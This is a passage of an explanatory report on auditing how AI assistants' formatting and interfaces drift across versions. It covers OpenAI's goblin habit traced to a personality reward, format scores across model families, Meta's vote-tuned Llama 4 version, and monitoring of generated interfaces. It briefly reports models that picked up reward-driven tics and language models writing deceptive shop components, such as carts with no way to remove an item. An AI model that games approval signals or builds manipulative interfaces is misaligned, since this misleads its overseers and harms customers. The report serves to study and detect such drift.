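OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete public account of tracing a habit back to a reward, though it concerns wording rather than layout. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to have those words included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

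The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke down the traffic by the personality setting users had chosen in ChatGPT. One option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the habit wasn't simply a broad internet trend, which should have spread more evenly.

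That concentration could have come from the Nerdy prompt as easily as from a reward, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. But mentions had also grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

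This is a weaker version of the same-content audit, because two answers to one task can differ in many ways. The answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward could have been higher because of the playfulness rather than the goblins. Rewriting each answer to remove the goblin, then rewriting it again to put the goblin back, would have separated the effect of the goblins from that of the playfulness. The account also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences.

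The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions through training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred, and that reusing the model's own answers could strengthen it. In this account, some rewarded answers containing the tic became examples for later training, which made the next model more likely to produce it. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were also common, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

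OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of the creatures dropped. This didn't test whether the reward had caused the habit, because the model itself hadn't changed. If the Nerdy users had moved to other settings, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds whatever the cause. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant.

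The evidence that the reward started the habit is good but incomplete. The audit, the concentration and the rise during training all support that explanation. However, OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if goblins disappear from a future model's output, it will be unclear which step worked.

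Most of the steps in the goblin investigation also apply to formats. The shop can count a feature by release, split the count by context, compare the rewards of answers with and without it, track it across checkpoints and search the example answers. Detecting the feature would be harder, because a program can find the word "goblin" in any text, but recognising a highlighted comparison takes a reliable coder. It would also be harder to tell which uses are unwarranted, because many laptop requests call for a comparison, while few answers need the word "goblin". Most of the comparisons the shop finds may therefore be appropriate, as most mentions of frogs were.

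A later experiment helps explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on each of four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 trained models. They measured how much more often each model showed the habit under its training prompt than under the others. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some more unusual prompts did not. This difference was partly predictable in advance, because the further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more the habit tended to stay with that prompt. The average correlations were 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

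Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with example answers instead of a reward, so their experiment doesn't directly re-create OpenAI's case. But it does suggest that if the shop rewards purchases only on laptop requests, and tables then also spread in answers about deliveries, the analyst shouldn't take that as evidence that the reward didn't cause the change. A prompt for a shopping assistant is probably close to the default, where habits spread most easily.

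### Combined causes and deserved rewards

Even a well-run twin experiment may not have a single cause to find. Suppose the shop trains twins with both the old and the new base model, with and without the purchase bonus, and gets these shares of comparisons:

| | No purchase bonus | Purchase bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 30% | 40% |
| New base model | 35% | 60% |

The bonus adds 10 points with the old model and 25 with the new one, so the part of the rise attributed to it depends on which change comes first, as it did with contexts and policy. Removing one possible cause at a time can also understate a cause's effect. If clicks and purchases each reward comparisons enough to produce the whole rise, removing either one will leave the share at 60%, and neither will appear to have caused the rise. Combined effects like these may have contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of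 2025. According to OpenAI, each change in that update had looked beneficial on its own.

The objective may also have caused the shift because the new format is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of several models with those of people. It used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Both people and models mostly preferred structured answers, such as those with lists. The models preferred them 89.5% of the time, which would look like a severe bias without the human judgments for comparison. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vague or jargon-filled answers.

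When the researchers retrained a reward model to resist structure, its disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Someone auditing only the scores would have counted the retraining as an improvement. The human judges saw the answers only once and didn't have to act on them, so their approval doesn't establish that lists helped them. Their approval does mean that a shop that finds its reward favors comparisons should check what customers prefer before training that preference away.

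## Measured format changes across chat assistant versions

Outsiders can send the same prompts to successive versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and compare the answers, although they can't retrain these models with a different reward. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit for this and reports results for three collections of human votes and for chat models from several companies.

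### How the toolkit scores a trait

The toolkit gives a language model, called the annotator, pairs of answers to the same prompt and a list of 40 traits, such as "uses more bold and italics text". For each trait, the annotator picks the answer that shows it more, or marks the trait as fitting both answers or not applying. The toolkit then compares these picks with human votes to find which traits people reward, or with a set of picks that always favors one model's answer to find which traits that model shows.

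The result is a *strength* score:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The annotator sees the two answers in random order, so the toolkit sets chance agreement at 50%, and κ is 2 × agreement − 1.

Suppose the laptop shop's old and new assistants both answer the same 500 requests. The annotator finds that the two answers differ in how much bold text they use in 400 of the pairs, and that the new assistant uses more in 300 of those. Relevance is 0.8, agreement is 0.75 and κ is 0.5, so the strength is 0.4. The strength also equals the number of pairs in which the new assistant used more bold minus the number in which it used less, divided by the total number of pairs, or (300 − 100)/500.

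A weakness of the score is that it measures how consistently two versions differ, but not by how much. If the new assistant added one bold word to every answer, the strength would be 1, the same as if it had put half of every answer in bold.

Multiplying κ by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the ranking. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the annotator found one answer more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, but people usually chose the more offensive one (κ = 0.74). If traits were ranked by κ alone, offensiveness would be the one voters rewarded most, but multiplying by relevance gives it a strength of only 0.005.

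### Which formats win votes

Among 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024, the two traits with the highest strength were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Bold and italics scored 0.08, and conciseness scored −0.09. Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, which combines prompts from several public datasets, and PRISM, which concentrates on controversial topics. Separating strength into its two parts gives a fuller picture of how people treated structure:

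| Votes | Pairs that differed in structure | How often the more structured answer won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| MultiPref | 47% | 75% | 0.23 |
| PRISM | 20% | 73% | 0.09 |

PRISM has the lowest strength, even though its voters chose the more structured answer more consistently than Arena's voters did when the two answers differed in structure. Most pairs on these topics were about equally structured, so PRISM's voters rarely had that choice. An analyst who tracks strength over time should therefore report both how often paired answers differ in structure and how consistently voters choose the more structured one. Otherwise, a change in what people ask about could be mistaken for a change in the formats they prefer.

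In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. All of them tended to favour the same traits, but to different degrees:

| Judges | Verbosity | Structured formatting | Bold and italics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.16 and 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb, though they didn't test this. The differences are modest, but a company that replaced expert judges with an AI judge would probably reward formatting somewhat more.

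These scores are correlations. The annotator also tended to label the more structured answer as more factually correct, so accuracy may explain some of the apparent preference for structure.

### Ten models compared with GPT-4o

For the comparison over time, the researchers sent 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena to ten models and compared each answer with one from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A positive score means that the model showed the trait more than GPT-4o did:

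| Model | Bold and italics | Structured formatting | Verbosity | Ends with a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.85 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.58 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
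| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.10 |

Most of these figures have a 95% interval of ±0.05 to ±0.09. GPT-5-Chat used more bold than GPT-4o in at least 69% of the pairs, and its successor used less in at least half of them. Structure and length fell just as sharply, and GPT-5.3-Chat reversed only a little of these drops. Claude went from using less bold and structure than GPT-4o to using more, with a smaller change in length. The last step for Claude also involves a change of product line, from Sonnet to Opus. Gemini used a lot of bold throughout.

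Across all 40 traits, the average gap between a family's most different versions was 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the GPT versions were released closer together. Format and tone can change separately. Gemini's score for complimenting the user's question fell from 0.55 to −0.03 between versions 2.5 and 3, while its use of bold hardly changed.

The annotator for these scores was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could be biased toward Gemini models. Findeis and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5. The fall in bold from GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat was just as clear, from 0.62 to −0.64, and both annotators scored all three Gemini models near 0.7. Smaller differences between companies depended more on the annotator. The Gemini annotator gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.3-Chat almost the same score for bold (−0.42 and −0.43), but the Claude annotator scored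 them −0.18 and −0.54. The annotators disagreed most about the politeness of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Gemini annotator scored 0.47 and the Claude annotator −0.22.

A weaker annotator can also move scores closer to zero. When GPT-4o-mini judged a smaller set of pairs, GPT-5.3-Chat's score for bold was −0.07 instead of −0.43. A program can count bold text, so an annotator is more useful for judgements such as which answer has more structure. Two of the researchers checked Gemini's judgements on 101 pairs. When they and Gemini both found a difference in structure, they chose the same answer 89% of the time, compared with only 64% for factual correctness.

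### What could explain the reversal in the GPT series

GPT-5.1-Chat had far less structure than GPT-5-Chat, and less than GPT-4o. If training on approval always pushed assistants toward the formats that voters like, GPT-5.1-Chat should have had at least as much structure as GPT-5-Chat. The three families also changed in three different directions, although all three companies could see the same public votes. Both findings are evidence against a steady movement toward approved formats.

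Approval could still explain a fall in formatting, because the approval that matters to a company can change. The Arena votes date from more than a year before GPT-5.1, and people who see bullet points every day may tire of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes that model's changes in tone and flow to user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". A fall in formatting could therefore come from a reward that began to penalise it, new example answers, or a decision by designers.

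OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer and more conversational, but doesn't mention plainer formatting as an aim. Its sample answer to a request for relaxation tips still has bulleted lists and headings with emojis.

One reason the samples look so different from the scores may be that Findeis and colleagues didn't use ChatGPT itself. They sent their prompts through an API, a connection that lets programs query a model directly, without the hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured how much this matters. They put 50 health questions to two models, three times each through the API and three times through ChatGPT, with no memory or personal settings:

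| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Headings per 100 words | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Bold or italic passages per 100 words | 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Answers that invite a reply | 71% | 98% | 99% | 67% |

Between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, the use of bold and italic text rose more than sevenfold through the API but by about a quarter in ChatGPT. The rises differ because GPT-5.3 used about four times as much of this formatting in ChatGPT as through the API, while GPT-5.4 used less in ChatGPT. This wasn't a simple upgrade, since GPT-5.3 was the quick default model and GPT-5.4 was a reasoning model with web search. The reversal from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is well established for the API, but whether ChatGPT's users saw one of similar size is unknown.

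To find out whether a reward caused the reversal, OpenAI would need its training records, including the rewards for both models, the example answers and the checkpoints between them. Even those might only narrow the possible causes unless the company also trained a pair of models in the same way except for that reward.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, and anyone could download it. The version that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena was a different one. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the Arena version, but LMArena had published more than 2,000 of its contests, as Willison records. They gave the same prompts to the public version and scored the pairs. The right-hand column shows how strongly Arena voters had rewarded each trait in 2024:

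| Trait | Arena version compared with public version | Reward in 2024 Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| More formal | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |

In nearly every pair, the response from the Arena version of Llama 4 was longer and had more bold text. One would expect these differences from tuning a model to win votes. Meta told The Verge that this version was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

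The changes in tone match the 2024 votes less closely. Enthusiasm and engagement rose as consistently as length did, although voters had hardly rewarded them. Voters' tastes may have changed by 2025, or Meta may have used a different source of preferences. Enthusiasm could also have been a side effect of training on chatty examples. The strength scores don't show which trait Meta pushed hardest, because they are all close to the maximum.

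The rankings suggest that formatting was only part of the Arena version's advantage. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it ranked second on the leaderboard and fifth with style control, which at the time adjusted for length and Markdown. The public version later entered at 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The comparison is rough because the rankings come from different days and the 32nd place doesn't seem to include style control. But if length and Markdown had accounted for most of the lead, the Arena version should have dropped many more places with style control.

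Maverick provides better evidence of tuning for votes than the GPT series does about OpenAI's rewards, because Meta confirmed that it had tuned Maverick for chat. But Meta hasn't said whether the two versions also differed in their example answers or system prompts, so connecting the bold text to a reward would require Meta's training records.

### What a fixed set of prompts can miss

Sending every version the same prompts, as in a replay, rules out a change in users as the cause of a difference, but the result depends on which prompts the researchers chose. GPT-5.4 used bold or italics nearly seven times per 100 words when Pu and colleagues asked it health questions through the API. It used no Markdown in the writing samples collected for *The Last Fingerprint*, even without an instruction to write plain prose. A test that used only essay prompts would therefore miss any change in how a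 model formats advice.

A fixed list of traits has a similar problem. The 40 traits in Feedback Forensics don't include the use of tables, the change the laptop shop cares about most. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested methods that look for differences nobody has listed in advance. In one, a language model describes how two answers to each prompt differ, and software groups similar descriptions. A language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "this version uses more tables", and a judge tests the hypothesis on new prompts.

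A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 real chatbot requests revealed a formatting change that Google hadn't documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview of the next one. The share with mathematical notation roughly doubled, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The same methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 requests were likely to elicit this assumption, so the model's responses never stated it. The laptop shop could likewise miss a new habit of boxing expensive machines if few of its test requests had expensive machines to choose from. It should draw its prompts from its own customers' requests and include enough of each kind for such a habit to appear.

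A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 to reduce teasers such as "If you want…", and its *Changelog* records an August update to the model behind the API name "chat-latest". A score for follow-up questions could therefore differ between two tests run under the same model name.

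## Monitoring interfaces that a model generates from scratch

A *generated interface* is a screen that a model composes or codes for one request. It can contain sliders, maps, calculators and buttons as well as text. If a customer asks for a university laptop under $900, the shop's assistant might write a small program that reorders four laptops as the customer drags a slider for weight. It might give the next customer who makes the same request a quiz instead.

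### Google's pages and OpenAI's components

On 18 November 2025, Google began offering generated interfaces in its Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which a model writes the answer. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes the app's "dynamic view", in which Gemini designs and codes a complete response to each prompt. Google started a second experiment in the app, "visual layout", the same day, and some users at first saw only one of the two. In AI Mode, the feature went first to paying subscribers in the United States.

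In the system described in *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), a model receives detailed instructions and has access to a server for web search and image generation. The model writes a single web page, small programs correct common faults, and the user's browser displays the result. The paper prints the instructions for an early prototype, which run to about 3,000 words and include the rule "Build Interactive Apps First", under which a user who asks the time should get a working clock.

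OpenAI released its version, Intelligent UI, on 7 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers got it first, and the rollout to Free and Go plans began the next day. ChatGPT can now mix text with side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators and games, and chooses the format automatically. GPT-6 builds these answers from a library of ready-made components. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) reports that a compiler turns the model's output into an interface while the model is still writing.

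OpenAI trained the model to make these choices. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, the company said it had expanded its training methods to cover decisions about content, layout, visuals and interaction. This included evaluating the model's interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness. GPT-6 learned how to organise information, when to use interactive elements and when plain text is enough. The quoted statement doesn't specify whether people or models evaluated the interfaces, or whether users' clicks and ratings also counted.

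The two designs suggest different causes to check first when formats drift. Google's published system relies heavily on its instructions, so an analyst should start with edits to the prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues removed the prompt's "core philosophy" and the accompanying examples, the pages' Elo rating, a score based on paired contests, fell from 1,553 to 1,451. That gap means pages made with the full prompt would win about 64% of contests against pages made with the reduced one. With Intelligent UI, the evaluations used in training are as plausible a cause as prompt edits, and separating them from other causes would require the training twins described earlier.

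Users can also change the mix of formats. ChatGPT's Pro reasoning option doesn't support Intelligent UI, so the share of interactive answers would fall if more people chose it. Users can also reduce the amount of visuals, according to Under30CEO's *ChatGPT Interface Gets Visual*. An analyst should record both settings as context.

### What raters preferred

Leviathan and colleagues compared their generated pages with four alternatives. They used 92 prompts from LMArena, the site that runs Chatbot Arena, and 100 requests for information that they chose themselves. Two raters judged each pair and could call it a tie. The figures below are percentages of judgements:

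| Alternative | LMArena: preferred generated page | LMArena: preferred alternative | Information: preferred generated page | Information: preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website made by a hired developer | 35.3 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 55.5 |
| Markdown answer | 82.8 | 13.9 | 90.5 | 6.5 |
| Top Google search result | 90.0 | 6.7 | 73.5 | 19.0 |
| Plain text | 97.0 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 3.5 |

The developers' websites beat the model's on both sets. Their lead of about 15 points on the LMArena prompts has a margin of error of at least 13 points, so only their 25-point lead on the information requests is clear. The developers were freelancers who earned $100 to $130 per site, spent three to five hours on each and were free to use AI tools. A design team with more time might have won by more.

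The preference for generated pages over Markdown is too large to be chance, but the test left out the wait, one of the main drawbacks of generated pages. A page often took a minute or two to generate, and the raters saw pages that were ready in advance. They also only picked the result they preferred, which doesn't show that an interactive page would help someone choose a better laptop. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports an improvement of up to 72% in human preference over chat interfaces. A company that trains or tests its assistant on approval therefore has a strong incentive to replace text with generated pages, whether or not they help people decide.

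### Why the usual log stops working

The log described earlier is designed for a policy that chooses from a menu of formats. A model that writes its own pages has no such menu, so if none of its pages contains a plain list, an analyst can't tell whether the model avoids lists or had no reason to use one.

Propensities are hard to record for an assistant that writes text, and harder for one that writes code. If a page has 5,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, the probability of the whole page is about 10⁻²²⁹. An estimate that weights each page by the inverse of its probability would depend almost entirely on one customer.

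Generated screens rarely recur, as *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) notes about its own candidates. So the analyst also can't wait for a page to reach 1,000 customers and count the sales, and has to compare features that many pages share, such as a highlighted laptop or a slider.

Content and format are harder to separate too, because the model produces them together. Google instructed the model in its prototype to gather data first and then make a design that the data could fill. If suppliers add battery figures in June, battery charts may appear even though the model is no more likely to chart the same data than before. The shop can reduce this problem in tests by giving both versions of the assistant the same facts and asking only for a presentation, although each version will still choose which facts to leave out.

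A model can produce a pattern that isn't on any existing feature list. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked shop components written by language models against an existing list of 35 deceptive design patterns. They had to add one, which they called "no way back". It appeared in 31 components, including eight shopping carts that gave customers no way to remove an item. A program that counted only the original 35 patterns would have missed it.

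### Storing what the customer saw

Saving the page's code isn't enough to reproduce the page. In Google's prototype, the code contains a description of each picture, and the server finds or generates the picture when the browser asks for it. Opening the same code a month later could show different pictures. The page also loads its styling software from an outside server, and that software may have changed by then.

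The shop should therefore save an image of the finished page at the customer's screen size, along with the page structure, which is the browser's record of every element's text, position, size and colour. A program can use the structure to measure how much larger one laptop's picture is than another's, and the image shows whether any text was unreadable or hidden behind a banner.

Both the model's original output and the corrected page are worth keeping. If an update to the correcting software starts deleting faulty buttons, pages will have fewer buttons although the model hasn't changed. Error rates can also vary between models. On the LMArena prompts, Leviathan and colleagues found errors in 60% of outputs from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in none from the 2.5 and 3 models they tested. A shop that upgraded from one of the older models might see more interactive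 pages just because more of them worked.

With Intelligent UI, the interface appears piece by piece, and GPT-6 can begin answering before it has finished thinking. In a shop that worked this way, a customer might click on the first of four laptops before the others appeared. Someone who saw only an image of the finished page would wrongly think the customer had compared all four. The log should therefore also include when each part appeared and when the customer first clicked.

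### Comparing two versions: a worked design

Since the model doesn't supply a usable propensity, the analyst has to estimate the distribution by sending the same requests many times. Chen and colleagues generated every component six times under each set of conditions, because earlier work suggested that six would reveal most types of deceptive design. Six is too few to estimate a frequency. A pattern that appears in 10% of a model's pages has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in six attempts, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 attempts.

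The methods below are borrowed from general statistics and software testing. The sample sizes come from arithmetic, not from a trial on generated interfaces.

Suppose the shop wants to compare the May and June versions of its assistant. It draws 200 requests from its logs and has each version generate ten pages per request, for 4,000 pages in all. Both versions get the same date, customer profile, screen size, product data and stored search results. For reasons explained below, the shop also runs the May version again on another day, which brings the total to 6,000 pages. At a minute and a half per page, these take 150 hours to generate, or three hours if the shop runs 50 at once.

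The choice of 200 requests and ten pages is a compromise. The table shows three ways to divide the same 4,000 pages. It assumes that highlighted laptops rise from 30% of pages to 36%, and that the size of the change varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Requests | Pages per request from each version | 95% interval for the overall change | 95% interval for one version's share on one request |
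|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | ±6.3 points | up to ±15 points |
| 200 | 10 | ±4.0 points | up to ±31 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | ±3.2 points | too wide to use |

Using more requests makes the overall figure more precise. To see how the assistant treats individual requests, the shop could add a few important ones and generate 100 pages for each.

*Testing for any difference.* A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether a program can learn to tell which version made a page. The analyst trains a classifier on the page structures and images from 100 of the requests, then tests it on the 2,000 May and June pages from the other 100. If the versions behave identically, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy will be about 50%. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so an accuracy above 51.9% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The analyst can check this limit by repeatedly shuffling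 the version labels among the 20 pages for each request and recalculating the accuracy.

Accuracy also puts a lower limit on the total variation between the two versions' pages. Even a perfect classifier can't exceed ½ + ½ × total variation. Rearranging gives

total variation ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

If the classifier is right 58% of the time, at least 16% of May's pages would have to change to match June's mix, or about 12% after allowing for sampling error on these requests.

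The classifier could reach 100% for a trivial reason, such as the May pages showing a May date and the June pages a June date. Repeating the test on the two May runs should expose this kind of mistake, because a classifier that can tell them apart must be using something other than the version. A 16% difference also may not reflect a change in presentation, since the June version might just write longer product descriptions.

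*Counting known features.* The analyst next codes all 4,000 pages for the usual features, such as highlighting, order and defaults. This can catch narrow changes that the classifier misses. Suppose 2% of June's pages have a countdown timer and none of May's do. Even a classifier that used the timers perfectly would gain only one percentage point of accuracy from them, which is less than its standard error. A direct count would find timers on 40 pages in June and none in May.

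*Looking for unlisted features.* To check whether the feature list explains the difference, the analyst trains another classifier on the coded features alone. If this classifier is 53% accurate and the one trained on the full pages is 58% accurate, something outside the list has probably changed.

The analyst then takes the pages that only the full classifier identified correctly and uses software to group similar ones. People look at about 20 pages from each group and try to name what the pages have in common. In one group, each laptop might have a dial with a "match score" out of 100. The analyst writes a definition of the dial, checks that the coder can recognise it, and counts it in a fresh set of pages from both versions, because the software will also find groups in random variation. If the dial appears in 8% of June's new pages and hardly any of May's, the analyst adds it to the list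 and can count it in every page the shop has stored.

### Operating the page

A picture of a page shows only its opening state. The shop also needs a *test agent*, a program that uses the page as a customer would. It could open each menu, sort by price, remove the highlighted laptop, close any pop-up, and go to checkout and back. The shop should save an image after each step. These images can reveal a pre-ticked warranty, or a sorting control that leaves the most profitable laptop at the top whatever the customer selects.

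Ten controls with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, too many for the agent to try, so it should follow a fixed list of tasks on a copy of the shop where purchases aren't real. With 500 pages per version, the analyst could detect a rise from 1% to 5% in the share of pages where a task fails, but not a rise from 1% to 2%. Like the coder, the agent has to stay the same for both versions. Checks for hidden tricks also need some human review, since the web-auditing agent mentioned earlier did poorly on hidden information.

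Chen and colleagues found a partial substitute. They excluded interactive code so that people could annotate more than 1,000 components, and asked each model three questions about its design, including what would make the component appear and what users could do with it. The answers revealed problems that the pictures didn't. For example, a model explained that its sign-up form appears over the page when a non-member adds something to the cart, and the form has no close button. However, a model's description may not match what its code does, so the answers can guide a test agent but not replace it.

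### What a component catalogue makes countable

A *component catalogue* is a fixed set of interface parts from which a model must build its screens. Google's *A2UI v0.9*, published on 17 April 2026, is a standard for systems that use such catalogues. A developer supplies the catalogue, which for a shop might contain its own buttons, product cards and tables. Google's software uses the catalogue to write instructions for the model, and the model replies with a structured description of the screen. The software repairs the description where necessary and checks it against the catalogue. The shop's website or app then draws the screen with its own components.

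This restores some of what free code takes away:

| | Component catalogue | Free code |
|---|---|---|
| Parts the model could have used | The catalogue lists them | Nobody has a list |
| Tables, cards and charts | A program counts their names | A program has to infer them from the rendered page |
| Defaults and initial sorting | Visible if they are settings of a component | The analyst may have to operate the page |
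| New kinds of part | Appear when developers add them | Can appear on any page |
| What still escapes | Wording, omissions and unusual combinations | The same, plus behaviour hidden in the code |

A model limited to a catalogue of components can still produce far more layouts than a system with a short menu. With only 20 components, a column of six can take 64 million forms, even before counting differences in the text. The model can also combine simple components to imitate ones the catalogue lacks. If there is no "top pick" badge, it can make one from a coloured box and a text label, and a count of badges will still be zero. The cart without a remove button is also built from ordinary components, each of which would pass the check.

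Component names, like the format labels discussed earlier, can also stay the same through a redesign. One description may also look different on a phone and on a laptop, because different software draws it. The shop therefore still needs the rendered images.

A2UI software can switch catalogues while it runs, to suit a user's permissions or device, so the log must include the catalogue used for each request. Switching catalogues could also restore the randomised display needed to measure lift. The shop could remove the highlighting component for a random 10% of requests and compare purchases between customers whose assistant had it and those whose assistant didn't. It should compare the groups as assigned, even if the model sometimes builds its own highlight from other components. If the model writes free code instead, the shop could randomly instruct it not to highlight anything, but would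 have to check how often highlights still appeared.

OpenAI's library should give the company similar advantages for Intelligent UI. But the model still decides how to combine the pieces, and those combinations are hard to count.

### Interfaces fitted to one person

Personalisation is another possible source of drift. Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 400 mobile screens and asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two people picked the same screen only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25). Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and close to chance for several types of screen, including media players and login pages. Some people wanted pictures that others found distracting, and some preferred simple screens while others wanted complete ones.

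The researchers then built a system that shows a new user eight pairs of screens and estimates which of the earlier participants that person resembles. For each later request, a model generates 16 candidates, and the system picks the one that similar people would probably like. Twelve new users compared its choices with three alternatives:

| How the system produced the screen | Win rate |
|---|---|
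| One screen, with no information about the user | 41.25% |
| One screen, based on the user's written preferences | 47.5% |
| Best of 16, chosen by a model that read the written preferences | 50.9% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the learned preference system | 60.35% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because both methods chose from the same 16 screens. They picked the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases. The learned system may have won mainly because it had learned the general preferences of the first 20 people. In an earlier test on stored judgements, it predicted 61.1% of a new user's choices before asking any questions and 62.1% after all eight. The 12 users were all aged 25 to 32 and came from one university's mailing list, so the gains may not apply to a shop's customers.

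*AlignUI* (2026) guides the model during generation with 720 preferences, collected from 50 people, about how predictable, efficient and open to exploration a control should be. More than 70 other participants rated the resulting interfaces as closer to their preferences than those the model generated without this guidance.

A system that generates 16 candidate screens and picks one is useful for monitoring because it creates a small menu for every request. The shop can classify all 16 and compare them with the screen it displayed. If screens with a highlighted laptop make up 30% of the candidates in both January and June, but rise from 40% to 60% of the displayed screens, the selection step has changed. If their share of the candidates has also risen, the generator has changed.

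The shop could also choose a candidate at random for a small share of requests. If five of the 16 candidates have a highlighted laptop, the propensity of a highlight is 5/16, and the weighting method described earlier can be used again. The candidates may differ in other ways, so this measures the lift of pages with a highlight, not of the highlight alone.

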